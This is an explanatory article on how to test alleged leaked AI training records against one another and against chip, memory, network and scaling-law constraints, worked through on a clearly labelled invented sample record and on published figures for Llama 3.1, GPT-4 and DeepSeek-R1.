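# Checking alleged AI training records against physical, economic and scaling-law constraints

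## What a training record claims and why its figures constrain each other

A training record is any document that supposedly describes how a developer trained an AI model, such as a configuration file, a log, a graph of the model's progress, a set of power readings or an invoice for rented chips. These records matter when a developer has agreed not to train models above a certain size and somebody produces documents to show that it broke the agreement. The person judging the documents may have no access to the developer's computers and no way of knowing whether they came from an employee, a rival or a hoaxer, but can still check the arithmetic. Training uses chips, time, electricity, money and text in amounts that depend on one another, so each figure in a record narrows the range of values the others can have. A consistency check tests whether the figures in a record agree with each other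 or with facts outside it.

### What a training run is

A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, to predict what comes next in a text. Training sets their values. The developer's software first cuts a large body of text into tokens, units about as long as a short word or part of one. It then repeats a cycle, perhaps a million times. In each cycle, it passes a batch of tokens through the model, compares the model's prediction of each next token with the actual one, and computes the loss, a single number that measures the error. It then calculates whether to raise or lower each parameter to reduce the loss, and adjusts them all slightly. Each cycle is called a step. A learning-rate schedule sets in advance how far each step moves the parameters. The software also saves a copy of the weights at intervals, called a checkpoint, so that a machine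 failure does not wipe out the whole run's progress.

Developers call this stage pre-training. Later rounds, known as post-training, turn the raw predictor into something that follows instructions.

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications, in a training run. Counting them takes some care, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has a report on the subject, but the usual estimate is six FLOP per parameter per token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies that formula to a dozen models. The formula includes only the parameters used to process each token, called active parameters, which are all of the parameters in a dense model but only some of them in a mixture-of-experts model.

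*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) documents one very large run in detail. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, using up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. In the main configuration, each chip did about 400 trillion useful FLOP per second. At that rate, a single chip would have needed about 3,000 years to finish the run.

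Large runs therefore use thousands of chips, and the common measure of how much hardware a run took up is the GPU-hour, which is one AI chip in use for one hour. A chip's data sheet gives its peak throughput, the most FLOP per second it can perform in a given number format. The format matters because chips handle shorter numbers faster. Meta measured its chips against their peak in BF16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. No large run reaches the peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. Model FLOP utilisation, or MFU, is the share of peak throughput that goes into the model's own arithmetic. Meta's team reported an MFU of 38 to 43%.

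### The documents a run leaves

Engineers write the configuration before the run starts. It sets the shape of the model, the batch size, the number of steps, the learning-rate schedule, the number format and the number of chips. Some of its entries imply others. For example, Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, and its parameter count can be worked out from the dimensions of those layers.

During training, the software writes a run log, typically with a line every few steps giving the time, step number, loss and speed, along with entries for errors, restarts and saved checkpoints. Plotting the loss against steps or tokens gives the loss curve, which drops steeply at first and then ever more slowly. Loss varies regularly enough across models of different sizes that researchers can fit a formula, called a scaling law, that predicts it from model size, data and compute. Developers use these formulas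 to plan training runs. Meta ran small experiments of between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP, extrapolated the results to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and arrived at a model of 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens. It then built a model with 405 billion parameters. An informed developer would therefore choose the model size from a fairly narrow range for a given compute budget.

Power data and invoices usually come from outside the engineering team. Meters may cover a rack, a hall or a whole site, and a whole site draws more power than its computers because cooling and power conversion also use electricity. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the site's total power divided by the power its computing equipment draws. A developer that rents its chips will also have invoices, which normally count chip-hours. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes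 chip-hours as the industry's standard billing metric.

Proposals for overseeing AI development call for much more than this. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes that developers keep a "training transcript" containing the data, settings and intermediate checkpoints. Inspectors could then check whether retraining from the transcript reproduces the weights that the chips' firmware logged during the run. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every workload with its GPU-hours, chip type, model and data; in their made-up example, one research job takes 96,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. Leaked company papers will contain less, and may include only figures, with nothing an inspector could rerun.

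### A compute cap and a report from inside

Suppose an agreement caps training compute. The *Summary* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants AI development halted or limited, gives the reasoning for such a cap: the most capable systems tend to be those trained at the largest scale, so compute is a useful if imperfect proxy for capability. The longer study behind it, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), lists verifying that no training run exceeds an agreed threshold as one of its three policy goals.

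The cap remains hypothetical, and governments' agreements in the autumn of 2026 fall well short of one. The dialogue on AI between the United States and China has no enforcement or verification mechanisms (War on the Rocks, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026), and the French-led safety declaration is voluntary (Global News, *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*).

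If a cap existed, employee reports would be one recognised way to police it. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, sensors for quantities such as power, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Whistleblower programmes are appealing because they need no new technology and large AI projects involve many people. Meta's Llama 3 paper lists 529 contributors, leaving out many of the staff who build data centres or handle procurement, some of whom would also have seen part of the project. It is less clear how well such programmes work. Scher and Thiergart think they are likely to be effective, but Baker and colleagues are more guarded, since a determined violator could confine the secret to a small and loyal group.

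These proposals are mainly concerned with a developer that breaks the rules and hides it. When someone produces records of a forbidden run, there is also a risk that the source has invented the violation. Baker and colleagues note in a footnote that financial rewards could tempt employees to make fake allegations, and that one remedy is to pay only when somebody can independently confirm the allegation. Sources could also have motives other than money. A government might want a rival's laboratory searched, or a dismissed engineer might want to get a former employer in trouble.

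The whistleblower programme that Baker and colleagues sketch would protect narrow disclosures, but not digital transfers of models, data or code outside secure channels. A verifier might therefore receive a list of numbers without the files behind them. Most kinds of forensic work would be harder without those files, but consistency checks can be done with the numbers alone.

### Authentic, possible, true

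A suspicious file raises three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the file is authentic, meaning that it came from the developer's systems on the date it bears and has not been changed since. The second is whether its figures are possible, given what chips can do and what the rest of the record contains. The third is whether the run took place.

The answer can be yes to one of these questions and no to another. An engineer may draft a real configuration for a run that management then cancels, so the file is authentic and its figures are possible, but nobody trained anything. An insider who is afraid to copy files may retype the figures at home from memory. That document is not authentic in the sense above, although the run happened, and the insider may misremember some figures and write down impossible ones. A patient forger can invent a run in which every number is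 possible.

Consistency checks can show only whether the training run described in a record was possible. To establish whether the record is authentic, a checker needs the file's digital signatures, its metadata and a history of who has held it. Establishing whether the run happened requires evidence from outside the record, such as the trained weights, the chips' logs or accounts from people who worked on it.

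An impossible figure does not prove forgery. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, for example, attributes 148 of 419 unexpected interruptions, or 30.1%, to faulty GPUs, but 148 is 35.3% of 419. The counts for all the causes add up to 419, so the percentage is probably the mistake, and it is no reason to think Meta invented the run. A failed check shows that at least one figure is wrong, or that the checker has misread what it refers to, but not how the error arose.

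### The sample record

The following record is invented and accuses no real developer. Its figures imitate Meta's published run, as a forger's might, because Meta's paper is a convenient template for a run of this size. In this example, a person who claims to work for an AI developer sends the record to the body that oversees a hypothetical cap of 10^25 FLOP.

| Document | Entry | Figure in the sample record (invented) |
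|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Model | Dense, 400 billion parameters |
| Configuration | Training data | 16 trillion tokens |
| Configuration | Steps | 1,000,000, each of 16 million tokens |
| Configuration | Chips and number format | 16,384 H100s, BF16 |
| Run log | Duration | 80 days from 6 January 2025 |
| Run log | Interruptions | None |
| Power data | Electricity | 9 GWh (9 million kilowatt-hours) |
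| Invoice | Total | $62.9 million |

At six FLOP per parameter per token, training a model with 400 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens takes 3.84 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the cap. If the run happened as described, the developer broke the agreement, and no reasonable change in how FLOP are counted would bring the total under the cap.

### Internal and external checks

An internal check uses only the record. A million steps of 16 million tokens each should total 16 trillion tokens, which is the figure the record gives. Running 16,384 chips for 80 days of 24 hours takes 31,457,280 GPU-hours, so an itemised invoice for the run should bill for about 31.5 million. These checks take little effort, and most leave little room for argument because the product should match the recorded figure, allowing for rounding.

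An external check compares the record with a fact from elsewhere, such as a data sheet, a market price, a scaling law or another developer's published run. The tolerances are wider than for an internal check. Meta's own utilisation varied by five percentage points between configurations of a single run, and another developer's engineers might do better or worse. Some external comparisons are also weaker than they look, because a forger can look up the same published figures. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023), a survey since extended to later models, lists 30.84 million GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, and the sample record's total is only 2% higher. A genuine record of a similar run could match that closely, but so could a record copied from the published figure.

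Checking a training record's figures against each other is a stricter test than checking each one alone, because a training run has fewer free choices than its record has entries. The number of parameters and the number of tokens determine the training compute. That compute, together with the type and number of chips, determines the duration, within the range of utilisation that engineers achieve. The number of chips and the duration determine the GPU-hours, which limit the electricity used and, at a given hourly price, determine the cost. The parameter and token counts also largely determine the final loss.

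The figures in a genuine record agree because one physical process generates them all, even if different departments write them down, whereas a forger has to make them agree. Suppose a forger decided that the 16 trillion tokens in the sample record looked too modest and changed the figure to 32 trillion. Either the number of steps or the batch size would have to double. So would either the training duration or the number of chips, and in both cases the electricity use and the invoice would have to rise too. The loss curve would also need to end lower, by an amount the forger would have to calculate.

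## Compare the computation implied by the chips with that implied by the model

The first check estimates a run's training compute in two ways, once from the size of the model and the amount of text, and once from the number of chips and how long they ran. If the record describes a real run, the two estimates should roughly match. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), the JRC report mentioned earlier, sets out both methods. The report is for regulators enforcing the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most capable. The hypothetical cap in the sample case is also 10^25 FLOP.

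### Counting from the model

Written as a formula, the usual estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The 6 comes from counting the arithmetic for one parameter and one token. A language model mostly multiplies numbers by parameters and adds up the results. In the forward pass, the software runs a token through the model, and each active parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. In the backward pass, the software works back from the error one layer at a time. At each layer it calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters, so that it can adjust them, and how the error depends on the layer's inputs, so that it can continue to the layer before. Each calculation takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes 4 FLOP and the total is 6. If a developer freezes some of the parameters, the software doesn't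 need to calculate adjustments for them, and Erben and colleagues count 4 FLOP for those instead of 6.

The short formula leaves out attention, the part of the model that compares each token with the ones before it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds a term for it, equal to 12 × layers × width × sequence length for each token. The width is how many numbers the model uses to represent a token, and the sequence length is how many tokens it processes as one piece of text. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. On sequences of 8,192 tokens, the extra term is about 0.2 trillion FLOP per token, or roughly 8% on top of the 2.43 trillion from the short formula. Erben and colleagues made a more detailed count for the whole training run and got 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with 3.8 × 10^25 from the short formula, but they recommend the short formula for most purposes.

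### Counting from the chips

The second formula is

training compute = chips × peak throughput × seconds × MFU

Multiplying the first three terms gives the maximum number of FLOP the chips could have done, which assumes they all ran at peak speed the whole time. Nvidia's data sheet lists the H100's peak in BF16 as about 989 trillion FLOP per second. The sample record has 16,384 of these chips running for 80 days, or 6,912,000 seconds, so the maximum is 1.12 × 10^26 FLOP.

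The sample record does not state an MFU, but a checker can find it by dividing the 3.84 × 10^25 FLOP that the model and its data require by the ceiling:

MFU = 3.84 × 10^25 ÷ 1.12 × 10^26 = 34%

That works out to about 339 trillion useful FLOP per second per chip, somewhat below the roughly 400 trillion that Meta reported. The figure is believable, so the sample record passes this check.

Every other term comes from the record or a data sheet, so any mismatch between the model and the chips shows up in the MFU. Suppose again that the forger doubles the tokens to 32 trillion, but this time forgets to change the chips or the duration. The MFU rises to 69%. With 48 trillion tokens it would be 103%, which is impossible because a chip can't exceed its peak. A checker can also calculate the minimum number of H100s needed to train the model on the original 16 trillion tokens in 80 days. It is about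 5,600 at 100% MFU, or about 9,400 at a more realistic 60%. Doing the same training in 80 days with 4,000 H100s would therefore be impossible in BF16.

### How much disagreement to allow

Erben and colleagues report that language model training typically achieves an MFU of 20 to 60%, and that the two methods agree within a factor of two even when the estimator has to guess some inputs. For 23 models whose developers published enough information to use both methods, the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4.

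They also suggest a much larger threshold for implausibility, with a regulator asking a developer for both estimates and taking a difference of more than tenfold as evidence that the developer has broken the reporting rules. That margin is sensible for avoiding accusations over minor errors, but it is too generous for a leaked record that describes more training than the chips could have done. A model that needed ten times the compute the chips would supply at an assumed MFU of 40% would imply an MFU of 400%, and anything over 100% is impossible. A very low MFU is possible, because badly written software can waste most of a chip's time and an employer can keep taking the chips away for other work. An MFU of 70% is therefore a stronger reason for doubt than one of 10%.

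The 20 to 60% range comes from work done in 2022, and some recent runs fall near the bottom of that range or just below it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, reports an MFU of 21% for its mixture-of-experts model during steady training, and 18% averaged over the whole run, including restarts. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated about 23% for DeepSeek-V3. Mixture-of-experts models tend to have a lower MFU because their experts, the parts of the model that only some tokens use, are on different chips. The chips have to send each token's data to the right experts and collect the results, and may have to wait for one another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* advises engineers to aim for an MFU above 40%, but a checker who used that target as a minimum would reject both of these runs.

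MFU also varies between designs with similar specifications. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) compares how fast the loss of several mixture-of-experts models fell during training. For much of the run, a model with 5.6 billion active parameters had a lower loss than a larger one at equal FLOP. The comparison changed when each model's FLOP was divided by its measured MFU to reflect the chip time used. Two genuine runs with the same training compute can therefore take different numbers of GPU-hours.

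The percentages being compared should also cover the same stretch of time. Meta's 38 to 43% covers only the time its chips were training. Over the whole run, the published 30.84 million GPU-hours give a ceiling of 1.10 × 10^26 FLOP, and 3.8 × 10^25 is 35% of that. The sample record's 34% is also an average over the whole run, so it should be compared with the 35%. The two are close, but Meta's run had hundreds of interruptions and the sample log shows none. If the log is right, the chips in the sample record lost no time to failures but ran more slowly than Meta's for 80 days. That is quite possible, but someone who copied Meta's total and left out the failures would produce the same pattern.

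Erben and colleagues admit that comparing the two estimates would not detect fraudulent reporting, because the regulator would still be relying on figures the developer supplied. They add that a discrepancy is hard to attribute to fraud when honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. The same leeway helps a forger. With the sample record's model, chips and duration fixed, any token count from 9.3 trillion to 28 trillion would give an MFU between 20% and 60%.

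### Ways to get the wrong answer

A checker can easily reject a genuine record by putting the wrong number into one of the formulas. The worst mistake is to use a mixture-of-experts model's total parameters instead of its active parameters. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active, and Reflection trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens. Using the active parameters gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, a third of the hypothetical cap, while using the total gives 7.2 × 10^25, seven times the cap.

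Peak throughput can also be misread, because a data sheet lists several peaks for the same chip. Nvidia's chips can skip half of the multiplications if the developer has set two out of every four parameters to zero in a fixed pattern. Nvidia lists a separate peak for this, labelled "with sparsity", which is twice the ordinary, or dense, peak. A model trained in the ordinary way cannot use this feature. This sparsity is unrelated to mixture-of-experts models, which people often call sparse too.

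Among number formats, the 8-bit FP8 doubles the H100's BF16 throughput, and newer chips are faster still in the 4-bit FP4. The sample record's MFU depends heavily on which peak the checker chooses:

| H100 peak used for the sample record (invented) | Ceiling (FLOP) | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| BF16, dense (correct) | 1.12 × 10^26 | 34% |
| BF16, with sparsity | 2.24 × 10^26 | 17% |
| FP8, dense | 2.24 × 10^26 | 17% |
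| FP8, with sparsity | 4.48 × 10^26 | 9% |

Forgers can make this mistake too. If a forger multiplied the largest number on the H100's data sheet, 3,958 trillion FLOP per second, by a realistic MFU of 40%, the result would be 1,583 trillion FLOP per second per chip, which is 160% of what the chip can do in BF16.

Many runs mix formats, using 8-bit numbers for most of the multiplications and longer ones where precision matters more. For such runs, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak for the shortest format, but warn that this may overestimate the compute. A checker with a leaked record would do better to calculate the MFU with both peaks and see whether either result is believable. The choice of format does not affect the comparison with the cap, because every operation counts equally.

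A log may also contain a "GPU utilisation" figure close to 100%. This figure usually comes from monitoring software and measures only the share of time the chip was doing something. It is not MFU, and a value of 97% is unremarkable.

Long texts are a smaller problem for most runs. Attention's share of the arithmetic grows with the sequence length, and for Llama 3.1 405B the extra attention term exceeds the short formula's result at around 98,000 tokens. Meta used sequences of about 131,000 tokens for only around 5% of the training, so the overall effect was small. In Beam's pre-training, attention accounted for only about 2% of the compute. The crossover point depends on the model's design. Epoch AI puts it at about 5,000 tokens for DeepSeek-V3 when it is generating text, and about 50,000 for Llama 3 70B. If a record describes a model trained mainly on very long texts, the short formula will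 understate the compute and make the chips look less efficient than they were.

### Reinforcement learning

In pre-training, the developer decides in advance how many tokens to use. Reinforcement learning is a kind of post-training in which the model writes several answers to each of many problems, and software scores the answers and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring ones more likely. The number of tokens depends on how long the answers turn out to be, so a configuration written before the run could not have given the total. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that answers grew steadily longer during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's reasoning model that was post-trained by reinforcement learning alone.

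Epoch AI tried to estimate the compute of that run soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Its formula, in the form it ended up using, was

compute = rounds × questions per round × answers per question × tokens per answer × active parameters × 8

The final factor would normally be 6, with 2 FLOP per parameter for generating each token and 4 for learning from it. But attention in DeepSeek's model requires an unusual amount of computation. At an average of 4,000 tokens, it takes about as many FLOP as the arithmetic for the parameters, which doubles the figure for generation to 4 and raises the factor to 8. The formula also assumes that the software adjusts the parameters once per round. Each further adjustment would add 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

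Epoch AI estimated about 8,000 rounds and an average of 4,000 tokens per answer from charts that DeepSeek had published. DeepSeek had not said how many questions it used in each round or how many answers it generated per question, so Epoch borrowed figures of 1,024 and 64 from one of DeepSeek's earlier papers. With 37 billion active parameters, the total came to 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch called the borrowed settings the biggest source of uncertainty and said the true number of questions could easily have been half as large.

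DeepSeek later disclosed, in a revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), that training R1-Zero took 512 H800 chips about 198 hours. At the peak of 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second that Epoch AI assumed for the H800, those chips could have done at most 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, so the earlier estimate implies an MFU of over 110%. Anyone who had treated that estimate as established would have judged DeepSeek's record impossible. If DeepSeek had the faster version of the chip, the MFU would still be about 85%. Most likely, the borrowed settings were wrong. At an MFU of 20%, the chips would have done about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a fifth of the estimate.

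This uncertainty mattered less when reinforcement learning was a small part of training. Reflection used about 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips over four weeks for Beam's reinforcement learning, according to *Beam Model Technical Report*. That is up to 7 million GPU-hours, whereas the figures for pre-training imply about 2.3 million. Erben and colleagues would count the compute used both to generate answers and to learn from them, but they say too little is known about this kind of training to give definitive guidance.

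The uncertainty is wide enough to put the total on either side of a cap of 10^25 FLOP. If the GB300s had the same peak as the chips in Reflection's pre-training calculation and all ran for the full four weeks, reinforcement learning would have used roughly 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP at an MFU of 5%, or 1.1 × 10^25 at 20%. Adding pre-training brings the total to 6.2 × 10^24 or 1.5 × 10^25. To narrow this range, a checker would need the number of tokens the model generated and the number of adjustments made after each round. The sample record covers only pre-training, which already exceeds the cap, so this uncertainty does not affect it.

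### A leaked account of GPT-4

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing its size, hardware or training compute. That July, Patel and Wong (2023) published an account of how OpenAI had trained it, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, for SemiAnalysis, a firm that covers the chip industry. They said they had gathered the information "from many sources". The details were behind a paywall but soon leaked to Twitter and Pastebin, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023). OpenAI never published figures to compare them with, so this account is much like a record from an anonymous source.

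Thompson (2023) reproduces the leaked text, which describes a mixture-of-experts model with about 1.8 trillion parameters, about 280 billion of them active. According to the text, OpenAI trained the model on about 13 trillion tokens. It gives the training compute as about 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP, on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days at an MFU of 32 to 36%.

The parameter counts are consistent with each other. The text describes 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, plus another 55 billion parameters used for every token, for a total of 1.83 trillion. Each token goes to two experts, so 277 billion parameters are active per token.

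The computation implied by the model also agrees with the stated figure. Six times 280 billion times 13 trillion is 2.18 × 10^25 FLOP, less than 2% above it. An A100's dense BF16 peak is 312 trillion FLOP per second, so 25,000 of them could perform at most 6.07 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days and 6.74 × 10^25 in 100. The implied MFU is therefore 36% over 90 days and 32% over 100, the same range as in the text. If a checker had used all 1.8 trillion parameters instead of 280 billion, the MFU would have exceeded 200% and the account would have seemed impossible.

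Some of the other figures are less consistent. The text gives a cost of about $63 million at $1 per A100-hour, which implies 63 million A100-hours. On 25,000 chips, that would take 105 days, slightly more than the 90 to 100 stated. It also gives a figure of about 560 trillion FLOP to generate one token, a thousand times the 560 billion expected at 2 FLOP per active parameter. These look like hasty rounding and typing errors, and they provide little evidence about whether the underlying information was true.

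The leaked text also includes a projection that GPT-4 could later have been trained on about 8,192 H100s in about 55 days. The text doesn't specify the number format. The projection implies an MFU of 56% in BF16, which would be impressive, or 28% in FP8, which would be ordinary.

### When the figures agree too well

An exact match between the stated and calculated MFU probably means that somebody calculated the stated figure from the others, because honest estimates for the same model normally differ by more than this. It is normal for an analyst to do this. According to the leaked text, utilisation was low partly because failures forced OpenAI to restart from checkpoints, so the figure must be an average over the whole run, and the natural way to get such an average is to divide one estimate by the other. The match shows that Patel and Wong, or their source, did the division correctly, but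 it is no evidence that OpenAI used 25,000 chips or 13 trillion tokens.

A different account of GPT-4 could also have passed this check. In June 2023, The Decoder reported a rumour that GPT-4 consisted of eight models with 220 billion parameters each. If two of those had handled each token, the same data, chips and dates would have given an MFU of 51 to 57%, still within the usual range. The compute check therefore cannot show which account is right, even though their active parameter counts differ by more than half.

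Repetition can make such figures look better supported than they are. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, gives GPT-4's training time as 90 to 100 days, the same range as in the leaked text. A checker who found this range in another document might count Lee's figure as a second confirmation, even if both came from the same leak.

When a record states an MFU, the checker should therefore find out where it came from. Engineers usually calculate MFU from the speed of the run, multiplying the tokens processed per second by the FLOP per token and dividing by the chips' combined peak. That speed is measured, so the checker can test it against the planned number of tokens and the reported duration. An MFU calculated this way should also be slightly higher than the average for the whole run, because it leaves out the time lost to failures. The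 gap was three percentage points for Beam. If the two figures are identical for a run lasting months, the record implies that the run lost no time to failures.

The totals in the sample record imply an average speed of 2.3 million tokens per second, or one step every 6.9 seconds. An investigator can next ask the source for a stretch of the run log with the time of each step. Most steps should take slightly less than 6.9 seconds, with gaps where the run stopped.

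## Check that the configuration would run and that the log looks like a long run

The sample record passed the compute check, but that check uses only a few of the settings in a configuration file. If other settings conflict, the training software will fail to start or will crash within minutes, and a forger who has never run the file may not know this. A log is harder to invent, because thousands of chips cannot train together for months without breakdowns, which leave traces in the log's timing.

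### Rebuild the parameter count

A typical language model is a stack of nearly identical layers. Besides attention, each layer has a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Nearly all the parameters are in rectangular grids called matrices, so a checker can count them by multiplying the number of rows by the number of columns in each matrix and adding the results.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the dimensions of Llama 3.1 405B: 126 layers, a width of 16,384, a feed-forward width of 53,248, and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Each layer has four attention matrices and three feed-forward matrices. Two of the attention matrices are 16,384 by 16,384. The other two, for keys and values, are 16,384 by 1,024, because Meta used 8 key/value heads of 128 numbers each instead of 128 heads. Two tables, one at each end of the model, convert tokens to numbers and back.

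| Part of Llama 3.1 405B | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, one layer | 2 × 16,384 × 16,384 + 2 × 16,384 × 1,024 | 0.57 billion |
| Feed-forward, one layer | 3 × 16,384 × 53,248 | 2.62 billion |
| All layers | 126 × 3.19 billion | 401.6 billion |
| Input and output tables | 2 × 128,000 × 16,384 | 4.2 billion |
| Total | | 405.8 billion |

The total should match the stated size almost exactly, since the omitted parts add only a few million parameters. A larger gap may be the checker's mistake. For example, older designs have two feed-forward matrices, and a checker who assumed two here would get 296 billion parameters and wrongly conclude that Meta's dimensions were false.

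The sample record gives only a total of 400 billion parameters. With Meta's other dimensions, 124 layers would give 399.5 billion, so the source could supply a believable set of dimensions. But 124 is a slightly unusual choice. Meta divided its layers among 16 groups of chips. Eight layers per group would make 128, but Meta removed one from the first group and one from the last because those groups have extra work, which left 126. A run with 124 layers and 16 groups could work, but the layers would be divided less evenly, and an engineer should be able to explain why that number was chosen.

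### Check the steps and the division of work

The sample record's steps and batch size multiply to the stated number of tokens. The sequence length allows a stricter check, because a batch normally contains a whole number of sequences. Meta's "16M" batch is 2,048 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or 16,777,216 tokens. A batch of exactly 16,000,000 tokens would be 1,953.125 such sequences, which no configuration could specify. If the sample record's batch size is Meta's figure rounded down, a million steps would process 16.8 trillion tokens, 5% more than the record states, so it is worth asking the source for the exact batch size.

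The batch size can also change during a run. Meta started at 4 million tokens, doubled that after 252 million tokens of training, and doubled it again after 2.87 trillion. On that schedule, training on 15.6 trillion tokens would take about 1.15 million steps. Multiplying those steps by the final batch size of 16 million gives about 18.5 trillion tokens, so a checker who missed the schedule would wrongly report an 18% discrepancy.

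The parallelism settings determine how the chips share the work, and their product should equal the number of chips. Tensor parallelism splits each matrix among several chips, pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different chips, and data parallelism runs several copies of the whole model on different parts of the batch. For Llama 3.1 405B, these settings were 8, 16 and 128, which multiply to 16,384. For very long sequences, Meta added context parallelism, which splits each sequence among 16 chips, and cut the number of copies to 8, so the product was still 16,384.

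*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists parallelism settings for four jobs on 2,048 to 16,384 chips, and each job's settings multiply to its chip count. If a forger raised the sample record's chip count to 20,000 without changing the other settings, the record would imply 156.25 copies of the model, but the number of copies must be whole. The ByteDance jobs trained mixture-of-experts models, whose configurations often also list expert parallelism. That setting usually reuses chips already counted, so it should be left out of the product.

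Tensor parallelism requires so much communication between chips that engineers usually keep it within one server. Meta's servers held eight chips each, and its tensor-parallel setting was 8. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Swiss team behind Apertus, an openly documented model with 70 billion parameters, had four chips per server and fixed the setting at 4. A setting higher than the number of chips per server would probably run, but slowly, and the record should show that lower speed.

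### Fit the model into the chips

Each H100 of the kind Meta used has 80 GB of memory. During training, it must hold the weights, gradients, optimiser state and activations. The gradients are the calculated adjustments for each parameter, and the optimiser state is the information carried from one step to the next to decide how to apply them. The activations are intermediate results that each layer keeps for the backward pass.

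In BF16, a weight takes 2 bytes. Meta added up its gradients in a 4-byte format. Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps a more precise copy of each weight and two running averages, at 4 bytes each. These three values take 12 bytes per weight, which agrees with Wan and colleagues' statement that Adam needs six times as much memory as the weights.

If the sample record used Meta's layer dimensions and parallelism settings, each copy of the model would occupy 8 × 16 = 128 chips, and each chip would hold about 3.1 billion parameters. The 128 copies would split the optimiser state among them. Activations take roughly 32 bytes per token for each unit of width. If the eight chips in a server share them evenly, each chip holds 0.54 GB per layer for a sequence of 8,192 tokens. The first group of chips has seven layers and may start on 16 sequences before the first sequence returns for its backward pass.

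| Held on one chip | Calculation | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 3.125 billion × 2 bytes | 6 GB |
| Gradients | 3.125 billion × 4 bytes | 13 GB |
| Optimiser state | 3.125 billion × 12 bytes ÷ 128 | 0.3 GB |
| Activations | 16 sequences × 7 layers × 0.54 GB | 60 GB |
| Total | | 79 GB |

The result is too close to 80 GB for such a rough estimate to show whether the configuration would fit in memory. Meta had to free memory early to train on sequences of this length, which suggests that it had little to spare. Developers who run short can also discard the activations and recalculate them when needed, which takes extra computation. A record whose activations seem slightly too large should therefore pass this check.

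The other rows are less flexible. If a forger set pipeline parallelism to 1 and data parallelism to 2,048, the product would still be 16,384, but each chip would have to hold 50 billion parameters. The weights alone would take 100 GB, more than an H100's 80 GB of memory, so the run would crash unless the configuration also divided them among the data-parallel copies. In any arrangement, the weights, gradients and optimiser state total 7.2 TB, which fills 90 H100s. The run could use fewer chips only by moving some of that data to the servers' ordinary memory, which is much slower.

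### Allow time for the network and the checkpoints

After each step, the copies of the model must combine their gradients and exchange the updated weights. With the settings above, each chip sends about 12.4 GB of gradients and 6.2 GB of weights. Meta's network links carried 400 gigabits, or 50 GB, per second, so the exchange needs at least 0.37 seconds. Steps in the sample record average 6.9 seconds, which leaves ample time. Even if all the data had to cross the most crowded part of Meta's network, which had a seventh of the full capacity, the exchange would take 2.6 seconds.

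On 10-gigabit links, the exchange would take about 15 seconds, which would make the stated speed impossible with these settings. Tensor and pipeline parallelism add more traffic, so this calculation, like the one Epoch AI did for DeepSeek-V3, gives only a minimum.

A checkpoint also takes time to write. The weights and optimiser state for 400 billion parameters take up about 5.6 TB. Meta's storage system could sustain 2 TB per second, so saving them would take about 3 seconds. At 10 GB per second, it would take over nine minutes, so a log showing a full checkpoint every five minutes on storage that slow could not be right.

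However, the log need not show a pause at each checkpoint. Wan and colleagues ran tests on 16,384 chips with a model of 256 billion parameters. A standard method stopped training for 13 seconds per checkpoint, while their method, which saves in the background, stopped it for 0.02 seconds.

### Look for chips and software from the future

The sample record's run begins on 6 January 2025. The H100 had been on sale since 2022, so the date raises no problem. If the record had named Nvidia's GB300, the date would be suspect, because Nvidia didn't announce that chip until March 2025. A favoured customer could have received early samples before the announcement, but not the 16,384 chips listed in the record.

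Software gives narrower dates because new versions appear often. The Apertus team built its training environment from Nvidia's images, which are ready-made bundles of software. Nvidia numbers them by year and month, so an image labelled 25.06 belongs to June 2025 and could not appear in a run that ended in March 2025. The checker should compare each version with the date of the log entry that names it, rather than with the start of the run, because engineers upgrade software during training.

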